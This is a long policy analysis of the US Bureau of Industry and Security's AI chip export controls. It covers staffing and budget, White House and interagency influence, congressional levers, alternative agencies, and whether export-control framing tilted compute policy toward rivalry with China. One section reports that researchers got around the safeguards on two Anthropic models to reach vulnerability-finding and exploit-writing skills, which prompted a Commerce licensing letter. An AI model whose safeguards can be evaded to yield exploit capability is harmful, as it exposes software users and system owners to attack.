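The average processing time is least useful for judging management, because it covers only finished applications and would hardly be affected by a few thousand still waiting for Kessler's or Lutnick's approval. BIS could settle much of the argument by publishing how long applications spend at each stage, including the wait for final approval. It already has to track most of those dates to apply its own deadlines.

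### Whether BIS mainly needs more money

A larger budget has supporters in both parties and among advocates of AI regulation. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) commended President Trump's 2027 request and urged Congress to grant the whole increase. There is strong evidence that some of the bureau's work needs more money. A dozen officers could not check data centers across the world, and investigators with 23 cases each will not pursue every lead. BIS also costs little compared with the trade it oversees. The applications it processed in 2024 were worth more than $500 billion, according to the House amendment, over 2,500 times its appropriation.

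Those who see direction and competence as the main problems can point to failures that had little to do with money. By the time of Warren's letter, BIS had added no company to the Entity List for nine months, while the administration reportedly held back more than 100 that officials had flagged as security risks. Staff had already done at least some of the work on those companies. Consulting the Pentagon before removing a license condition costs almost nothing. The administration had also withheld $20 million from BIS, which it called underfunded.

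The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) found that BIS had done too little to enforce its restrictions on sales to China and Hong Kong. Both sides of the debate over BIS's funding can cite this finding. The audit covered, among other things, checks on goods after shipment, which BIS had very few people to make. But the inspector general announced the audit in July 2024, after BIS's budget had doubled, so earlier increases had not been enough or had been spent on other things.

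More money would probably improve inspections and investigations, where BIS is plainly short of staff, but it would help less with decisions that wait on the bureau's leaders. It could also widen the gap between punishing violations and helping companies avoid them. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposes steps to keep compliance manageable as that happens.

Licensing is where the two explanations meet. At the cost per post in the 2027 request for engineers, about $308,000, replacing the 43 people whom Export Administration may have lost would take:

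43 × $308,000 ≈ $13 million

That is about 6 percent of the increase BIS is seeking. Refilling the vacated posts might not require new money, because a post usually stays in the budget when its holder leaves. If BIS has not eliminated those posts, it could fill them with existing funds.

Even with a full staff, the licensing office might not have much expertise in AI models. In its 2026 request, written after the administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS sought to add technical staff to support export cases, namely engineers, chemists and biologists. It did not ask for anyone to compare models.

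## Who directs the agency: the White House, other departments and Congress

More staff would help BIS carry out policy, but people outside the agency have usually chosen that policy. ECRA gives the main export-control powers to the president and the commerce secretary, who use them through BIS. The president can dismiss both the secretary and the under secretary who runs the bureau. BIS's influence therefore depends on how many decisions its superiors leave to it and how much they need its cooperation.

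### The White House and the October 2022 rules

The first AI chip rules began with President Biden's staff. Former officials told The Wire China that his team was instructed during the transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. The team later extended the plan to AI chips. Biden approved the controls in early 2022, and BIS published them that October.

Several of the planners had developed the ideas elsewhere. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which recommended export controls on China in 2021. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written reports on restricting chips and chipmaking tools for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By 2021 all four were in the administration, and former think-tank researchers were helping to set BIS's agenda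 from the White House.

Chhabra, who worked at the National Security Council (NSC), got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said the planners took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Biden told them to keep the controls narrow ("use a scalpel"), but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

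The White House also influenced the timing of the controls, going ahead before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar ones. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan hosted his counterparts from the two countries in January 2023 to persuade them, and both governments agreed by the end of the month.

Officials who ran a policy may exaggerate their own part in it, but the dispute over the 2023 revision also suggests that Commerce shared decisions with others. The White House and three other departments rejected its reported proposal to allow a chip like the A800, but the final rule included the wider geographic coverage that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo favored.

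### Fewer coordinators and fewer experts

In April 2025 President Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to run technology policy at the NSC. The administration later closed Feith's directorate and replaced it with a team for supply-chain security. In July the State Department closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. One former official criticized the closure, saying, "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." A spokesperson said the closure had streamlined decisions.

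The Wire China's sources said that BIS had been sidelined too, even as these offices disappeared. The administration reportedly drafted its May 2025 restrictions on exports of chip-design software to China without BIS staff. The restrictions were retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, and the administration lifted them in July after Beijing resumed some rare-earth sales. A former State Department official said that a few people, particularly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI advisor David Sacks, were making the decisions.

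The bureau was also losing the people best able to challenge such decisions. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025, and nine of the officials who left had been at BIS for a decade or more, according to TTNews. An office that handled policy toward particular countries and worked with allies on export controls had no staff. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff". A person familiar with the bureau's operations said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

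### The Affiliates Rule

BIS initiated the Affiliates Rule, which it published on September 30, 2025. Until then, Entity List restrictions had generally applied only to the organizations named on the list, so a listed company could buy through a legally separate subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed organizations. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a cloud operator and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the operator because their combined stake is 55 percent.

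The rule would have covered many new subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name each one. It would not have caught a smuggler with a nominally independent owner, and sellers would have needed reliable ownership records for their foreign customers. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler championed the rule even though career staff warned that it would be hard to implement, according to TTNews. The person familiar with the bureau's operations disputes that account.

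Days after the rule came out, China launched a broad program to limit American access to rare-earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in October, and BIS suspended the rule for a year starting on November 10, about six weeks after it took effect.

The suspension is still in place, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved its end date from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce, but BIS gave no reason for it. BIS also did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule, leaving them for later rulemaking. The restrictions will take effect again automatically in January unless BIS acts, so exporters have to prepare for restrictions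 that may never return.

BIS chose and wrote this policy, but a trade negotiation determined whether it applied. ECRA's exemption from the usual comment process lets BIS impose a control quickly, and it also lets an administration suspend one quickly as part of a bargain. Defenders can argue that access to rare earths mattered more to the United States than a rule about subsidiaries, but the suspension makes later controls less credible. Matt Axelrod, who ran Export Enforcement under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. That denial is harder to believe after the truce, and American officials still need other governments to help enforce the controls.

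### How the November 2026 rule came about

With the remote-access rule of November 2026, other departments pushed for tighter controls while BIS's leaders reportedly resisted. Caputo and Curi, citing six high-level sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5. After the first approval, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, were among those who pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, but according to one source, "they were refusing."

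On November 5 Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security advisor. The group sided with Bessent and went to the Oval Office at about 5 p.m. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick reportedly proposed developing some options and coming back. BIS had filed the extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension at 4:15 that afternoon, so the administration eased one control on China on the same day it agreed to tighten another.

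A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Several of the quoted sources clearly opposed Lutnick. One of them said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change the president's mind about the limits. If Lutnick succeeded, he may have been following Trump's latest wishes rather than defying an order.

Trump's public comments are consistent with that reading. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested on November 16 that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

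*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. But Trump had cleared sales of the more powerful H200. When asked about Commerce's delay in listing Megaspeed, Bessent told his interviewer to ask the department about "their internal processes" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

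### Who is responsible for a rule that others wrote

BIS announced the rule on November 15, ten days after the Oval Office meeting, and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. The rule changes ten parts of the export regulations, so a draft probably existed well before the meeting. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported months earlier that a small group was working on such a rule.

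An agency rarely announces that other departments wrote its rule. The wording may have been meant to credit the Treasury or to tell Beijing and the chip industry whom to blame, or it may simply be accurate. In any case, Commerce remains legally responsible for the rule. The Treasury has no power under ECRA to issue export rules, and according to the published text, the Commerce Department "is establishing" the new restrictions. A company with a question has to call BIS, and anyone who challenges the rule in court would have to sue the government over an action by Commerce.

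The arrangement could cause practical problems. Officials who did not write a rule may struggle to explain its ambiguities, such as how to add up the chips that several Chinese customers rent from one operator. The officials who did write it have little formal control over how it is applied. To add countries to the rule's high-risk list, for example, Lutnick has to consult only Rubio, who holds both of the posts the rule names. The Treasury has no stated role in that decision and does not normally review license applications. The Commerce Department, which reportedly resisted the controls, will therefore decide much about how strictly they are applied.

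In this case, Commerce's main power was to delay. Other departments could persuade the president, but they still needed Commerce to issue the rule. The president can overcome such resistance with a written order that sets a deadline, or by replacing the secretary. White House officials discussed removing Lutnick, according to *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. One official, however, said Trump had complete confidence in him. According to the same report, the administration had held off blacklisting companies including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

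Little evidence links the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force Trump announced in October 2026, to the chip decision. BIS credits only the Treasury and the NSC, and Caputo and Curi do not mention the force. Clayton, who leads it, pressed Lutnick about chips in May, before the force existed. Any influence it has over chips probably comes from Clayton's access to intelligence and to the president, since only Congress could give it licensing powers of its own.

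### What Congress can do

ECRA requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on how it carries out the law. These reports, like the newer ones on blacklisted companies, are useful only if they arrive on time. As of spring 2026, BIS had not published its report for fiscal 2024.

Under ECRA, the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee can also obtain export-control information, including license applications. A committee can make confidential records public only if the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, relied on a statutory right to information, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of chip licenses in November showed how much such records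 can reveal. However, the chips may already have left by the time a committee sees the license.

Hearings put officials' explanations on the record. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced in early December that Lutnick would testify voluntarily at a public Senate Banking hearing on December 17. Stanciuc, however, reported that the session would be a private, transcribed interview. A public hearing would let exporters and other departments compare his testimony with their own experience. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'Nobody likes Lutnik'*, some analysts see his appearance as a test of whether he will keep his job.

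The Senate must also confirm BIS's leaders. In July 2026 a nominee to oversee export controls promised to work closely with Congress and to keep American technology from helping adversaries' armed forces, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Such promises are not binding, and confirmation gives senators no influence over a post that the president leaves to an acting official. Export Administration had an acting head in spring 2026, after the administration withdrew its nominee, Landon Heid.

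Legislation is the strongest lever, but most of the recent proposals would leave the agency's place in the government unchanged:

| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS power over renting chips remotely | Passed the House in January 2026; Senate had not acted by August |
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act (Cramer and Kim) | Create new technical advisory committees | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026 |
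| Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act (Blackburn and Kelly) | Speed up decisions on the Entity List | Introduced in the Senate in June 2026 |

All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

A bill from Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the new committees review controls on chips, AI, robotics and other technologies. Members would sign nondisclosure agreements and serve three-year terms, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). The bill would also give Commerce 120 days to report on a 2025 measure against AI chip smuggling. Fixed terms would make it harder for one company's representative to become a permanent advisor, and nondisclosure agreements might let BIS show members a draft limit before publishing it. But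 better advice would have made little difference in the Megaspeed case, where the departments already knew enough to recommend a listing.

A bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, addresses that problem more directly. S. 4840 would speed up consideration of additions, removals and other changes to the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). The bill would help most if it also set a deadline for publishing a decision, because otherwise a committee of departments could vote quickly and then wait for Commerce to act.

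Other Senate proposals would require Commerce to track AI chips, or press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, according to the Associated Press. One would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China, which would move some power from the executive branch to Congress. Congress already has a similar right to review large arms sales, but the president can veto its attempts to block them, as Trump did in 2019 after Congress voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reviewing chip licenses might still deter an administration from approving sales it would find hard to defend in public.

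### Whether another agency should do the job

Members of Congress have also considered who should oversee advanced AI in general. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that covered both AI developers and sellers of large amounts of computing power. They listed four possible overseers: a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. In December they introduced a bill to create a review office inside Commerce, but Congress did not pass it.

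Separate proposals have covered parts of this work. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates called for a single agency to license both military and dual-use exports, but Congress never passed the legislation the Obama administration needed to create it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department run a mandatory testing program for advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already tests models.

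| Possible home | Legal powers now | Technical staff | Conflict of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger BIS | Export licenses, the Entity List, investigations and industry surveys | Chip and export-control specialists, few with expertise in AI models | The commerce secretary also promotes American exports |
| An independent export-control agency | None until Congress creates it | Probably BIS's current staff at first | No duty to promote exports, but still subject to pressure over trade and foreign policy |
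| The Energy Department | Control over some nuclear technology exports, and a vote on dual-use licenses | National laboratories with weapons scientists and supercomputers | It buys and uses large numbers of AI chips |
| CAISI | No power to compel developers or license exports | Specialists in testing models | It depends on the cooperation of companies it would have to police |

Strengthening BIS would be the quickest option, because it already has the legal powers and investigators. TTNews cites government personnel figures showing that BIS's headcount fell by 101, or 19 percent, after 2024, so part of the work would be replacing lost staff. Gregory Allen of CSIS called it "penny-wise and pound-foolish" not to invest in the bureau. However, a larger BIS would still answer to a secretary with commercial goals.

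An independent agency would remove that conflict by letting someone who is not responsible for selling American goods issue the rules. It might have listed Megaspeed sooner. But it might not have kept the Affiliates Rule in force, because presidents treat export controls as part of foreign policy and would want to direct the agency. Congress might be unable to protect the agency's head from dismissal, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that it could not protect the single director of a consumer finance agency. Creating the agency would also take experienced officials away from their work while the rules were changing quickly.

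The Energy Department could judge better than BIS whether a model could help design a weapon. Its laboratories have experts with the necessary clearances, and computers for demanding tests. But controlling AI chips mostly involves classifying products, checking customers and tracing shipments through shell companies. The department would have to develop those skills or take them over from BIS.

CAISI, by contrast, can examine AI models but has no agents or licensing officers, and developers might share less with it if it could punish them. Congress could leave exports with BIS, give CAISI a formal role in decisions that require knowledge of AI models, and put any mandatory testing in a separate office with its own legal powers. That division would match the staff each agency has, but BIS and CAISI would both still answer to the commerce secretary even if Congress put the testing office outside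 the Commerce Department.

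## Did housing compute policy in an export-control agency tilt it toward rivalry with China?

Moving compute policy to another agency would change the policy's purpose only if BIS had helped to set that purpose. There is an argument that it did. BIS sets controls by country, under a law that requires it to protect a national lead. Putting compute policy there, on this argument, led officials to concentrate on denying AI to rivals and to think less about whether models were safe, wherever developers built them.

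There is little doubt that compute policy has tilted toward rivalry with China. Ball observes that the government has so far used compute governance to limit or deny advanced AI to American adversaries, most notably China. It is unclear whether another agency would have acted differently under the same presidents.

### Who makes the argument

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* comes closest to arguing that it did. The essay traces the idea of restricting compute to AI safety researchers, including Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who worked on a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and later co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues. These researchers worried about misuse by anyone, but according to the essay, the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The essay argues that this shift blocked an international safety regime, because no rules for advanced AI can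 work globally without China's government and companies.

Other critics blame the idea of a race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments all profess support for responsible AI, while the arms-race frame leaves concrete limits "deferred, diluted, or displaced". Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) disputes two assumptions behind American policy: that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and that the country must not regulate AI at home because China will not.

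These writers mostly blame Washington as a whole. The Cairo Review essay names safety researchers, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Jake Sullivan, but says little about BIS as an institution. The claim that BIS itself tilted the policy goes further than theirs and needs separate evidence.

Defenders of the controls reject the contrast between rivalry and safety because they see keeping chips from China as one way to make AI less dangerous. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS from 2022 to 2025, told CSIS that all the chip rules had dealt with the national security risks of AI, and he expected the next generation of models to help with cyberwarfare and biological weapons.

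### The reasons BIS gave

If the agency's habits determined the policy, its stated reasons should have stayed much the same from one rule to the next. They changed a good deal:

| Rule | Dangers that BIS stressed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance | Buyers in China |
| October 2023 | AI models that help China surpass American and allied armed forces | Buyers in most countries of concern, and Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere |
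| January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, including AI's help to non-experts | Buyers everywhere, with easier terms for 18 partners |
| November 2026 | Companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries training advanced models | Data centers that serve those companies, and buyers in five countries with a diversion risk |

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that China had said it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the bureau based its case on how the Chinese armed forces and police were using computing power. A year later the bureau was more concerned with the AI models themselves, which could improve the design and use of weapons.

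The January 2025 Diffusion Rule had the broadest purpose. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". Responsible use could cover dangers that do not depend on which country trained a model, such as a chatbot helping a terrorist with a pathogen. But the rule's conditions dealt with theft and diversion. An approved data center had to guard a model's weights but did not have to show that the model was safe to run. The White House combined safety and rivalry in its explanation, warning that countries of concern misuse AI and "seek to undermine U.S. AI leadership".

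By November 2026 the purpose had narrowed again. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It listed weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as the dangers, but the restrictions applied whether or not a Chinese company's model was linked to any of them.

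The same agency wrote both the broadest and one of the narrowest of these justifications, which suggests that its superiors influenced the rules' purpose more than its own outlook did. But all four rules depend on where a buyer is or where its parent company has its headquarters, not on how carefully a developer tests a model.

### The law, the staff, the records and the lobbyists

The statute partly explains that constant feature. Congress declared in ECRA that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, and BIS cited the passage in its 2023 rule. The law also requires a license to export emerging technologies to, at least, countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Cremean (2026) describes great-power competition with China as one force that shaped these policies.

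However, ECRA also allows controls to prevent terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever the attacker's nationality. BIS has also used the law without singling out China. In January 2020 it required a license to export a type of AI software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images, and the requirement covered every country except Canada. Nazak Nikakhtar, the former Commerce official, told GZERO Media (2024) that AI had been a focus of export controls since ECRA passed, so the agency had some years of experience with AI before the chip rules.

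The backgrounds of BIS's leaders seem a weaker explanation. Estevez had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, and he described the semiconductor controls as a way of "impeding the PRC's ability to build the large-language models" that could threaten the United States and its allies. But he arrived in April 2022, after President Biden had approved the controls, so his career cannot explain the decision to restrict China's chips, though it may explain why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose him.

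The records BIS keeps could have influenced officials more gradually. A license file contains the buyer's address, its parent company and the number of chips, but no safety test results. Officials who work from such files will learn a lot about Chinese demand for chips and very little about how anyone trains a model. Surveying AI developers was a real safety task for BIS and would have provided that information, but the surveys ended after one round. No public evidence shows that BIS resisted or neglected the task.

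Lobbyists on every side also came to argue in terms of competition with China. Chipmakers argued that sales abroad keep the world on American technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, defended the bureau's budget in March 2025 by citing "escalating technological competition", according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). Dario Amodei, now head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a race with China could cause safety catastrophes. By late 2024 he was calling for limits on chips and chipmaking equipment to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, as The Cairo Review recounts. Safety advocates had an obvious reason to argue this way, since officials of both parties would listen. But they made the same case to Congress and the White House, so the export-control agency was probably not the reason they adopted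 it.

### A faulty safeguard treated as an export

The clearest sign that export-control tools can distort a safety policy is a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, which followed an American company's report that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and gain access to skills such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

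An American criminal could have exploited the weakness in the safeguards as easily as a Chinese spy, but the letter did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans. A product-safety regulator could have ordered the company to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model. Commerce had to present the problem as an export, and it cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia to justify restricting foreigners from every country.

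It also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised since 2009 that using hosted software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that Commerce may be left with only private, one-off orders like this one unless the government considers broader safety rules.

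BIS could have used the same tool more narrowly, however. In 2022 it had exempted foreign engineers in the United States from its new license requirement for AI chip technology, and it could have done the same for Anthropic's engineers from the start. On June 26 Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5, along with some "trusted partners" and their foreign staff. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical limits for worrying models, using the temporary control-list category in which it had placed the image-analysis software. Such limits would apply to all developers.

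The episode is also evidence that rivalry with China was not Commerce's only motive. Commerce interrupted the business of a leading American developer because of a flaw in that developer's product, which an official who cared only about beating China would have had little reason to do.

### Which duties survived January 2025

After the change of administration, BIS lost most of its AI safety duties and kept its controls on China. The developer surveys ended, and the proposal on foreign cloud customers, the control on model weights and the security standards for data centers never came into use. The new administration kept the license requirement for AI chips going to China and extended it to the H20.

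This fits the claim that an export-control agency keeps doing the work it knows. But the surveys depended on an executive order, which a new president could revoke in a day, and the chip controls had strong support in both parties. President Trump could have repealed the controls almost as quickly.

Stronger evidence comes from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. When Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that emphasized their shortcomings and security risks. CAISI is part of a measurement agency and has no country groups or licensing role, yet its work moved in the same direction as BIS's. The administration's priorities explain both changes more simply than the habits of either agency.

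BIS did not consistently deny China chips, either. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, after the president decided to allow sales of the H200.

### The rivalry came first

The main counterargument is that the government had already decided to compete with China over AI and picked BIS because its powers suited that purpose. The dates support this. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands. The commission also recommended seeking a commitment from China and Russia that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, so it did not think competition ruled out agreements.

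Sullivan went further in a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, when he called for "as large a lead as possible" instead of the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead. He also said the export controls on Russia proved that such measures could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as prevent dangerous sales. He gave the speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

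Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, calls the result the "Sullivan Doctrine" and argues that it contradicts itself. Sullivan promised a "small yard" of controlled technologies behind a "high fence", but he made the yard very large by treating computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security. Triolo also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, as saying that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. If the bureau traditionally held that view, Sullivan brought the broader goal to BIS from outside.

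Policies that BIS did not write have the same goal. The CHIPS Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, barred companies that took its subsidies from greatly expanding advanced chip production in China. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that rivalry with China had become the political justification for expensive industrial policy after much of Biden's social program failed in Congress. In 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, reportedly over Lutnick's objections. Commerce's interest in trade seems to have made that policy milder toward China, or at least slower.

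These dates also weaken the Cairo Review's account. Some researchers may have moved from a general concern about misuse to a specific concern about China, but the government did not. BIS was blocking sales to Chinese supercomputer centers in 2015, and it never had a general AI safety policy to narrow.

### Reactions in China and allied countries

Chinese officials have treated the chip controls as part of the debate over AI governance. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. On October 18, 2023, the day after BIS released its second set of chip rules, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply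 chain. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.

China also responded with its own controls. Triolo presents China's April 2025 licensing system for rare earths as a response to the American chip controls, but the timing suggests it was at least as much a response to tariffs, which Trump had raised sharply two days earlier. In June 2026, China restricted exports to 10 American companies and barred its government from buying from nearly 50. The Washington Examiner's *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (2026) describes these measures as a response to the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which BIS does not run.

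The controls have not stopped the two countries from talking about AI. China signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit two weeks after the 2023 rules came out. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the same month BIS restricted remote access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

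The critics can reply that these talks have produced very little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the only binding commitment at Bletchley as a promise to meet again. Chip controls are not the only possible reason for the lack of results. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement on AI and the United States refused, after Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

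Allied governments had mixed motives for joining the controls. Japan and the Netherlands accepted them under American pressure, and The Cairo Review says both still resist some aspects. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes the participation of chip-producing countries to alliance politics and a shared concern about China's capabilities. The Diffusion Rule caused more resentment because it ranked the allies. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) warned that making countries choose between the United States and China could alienate partners and strengthen China's position. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* similarly warns that heavy-handed controls could drive away allies the United States needs to shape AI norms.

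The Anthropic letter gave foreign customers a more immediate reason for concern. The day after the models went offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, advertising access without borders. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai could not have built its model in a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report growth in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Those models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Low prices could explain much of that growth, most of which must have come before the letter.

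### Whether denying chips makes AI safer

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest case that export controls serve safety. It compares AI chips to uranium and argues that governments should know where advanced chips are, so that terrorists and small pariah states cannot use them to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Export licensing, inventories and chips that report their location would all help track chips, and BIS could run much of this system.

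Their argument only partly fits BIS's policy. For rival powers, they rely mainly on deterrence, in which a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They reserve nonproliferation for "rogue actors" and think all nations share an interest in it, which would include China. BIS, however, has concentrated its chip controls on China, whose help would matter most in keeping chips from everyone else.

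Critics add that the controls may increase the danger from misuse of AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The Cairo Review notes that some of DeepSeek's models lacked the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that companies such as Anthropic emphasize. A terrorist could download such a model without buying any chips. But Meta, which had no shortage of chips, published powerful models before DeepSeek became famous, so companies have other reasons to publish.

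A compute policy designed only for safety would limit large training runs wherever they took place. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that combines export controls with production limits and hardware that stops a training run at a set amount of computation. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling. BIS's remote-access rule lets a data center rent a Chinese customer about 758 H100s without a license. If the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, the customer would reach that ceiling in:

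758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

An American developer with 20,000 H100s would reach it in about 15 days without needing a license from BIS. This difference in treatment makes sense if the danger lies in the Chinese government's use of the model, but not if it lies in the model itself.

Belfield tries to connect the two aims with a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could regain access to advanced chips by giving verifiable assurances. He argues that this would be less hostile to China than the present controls, which offer no such path. It would also need to cover only a tiny part of the trade, since he and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Technology may be the harder obstacle.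 Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the tools most useful for verifying a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are also the least developed.

In 2023, BIS asked about chips that could not be connected into large clusters. Sastry and colleagues list such networking limits as one way to enforce safety rules. China could have bought these chips for ordinary uses while the United States withheld the means to train the largest models. BIS did not adopt the design, and no public record explains why.

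### Separating the agency's influence from the government's choice

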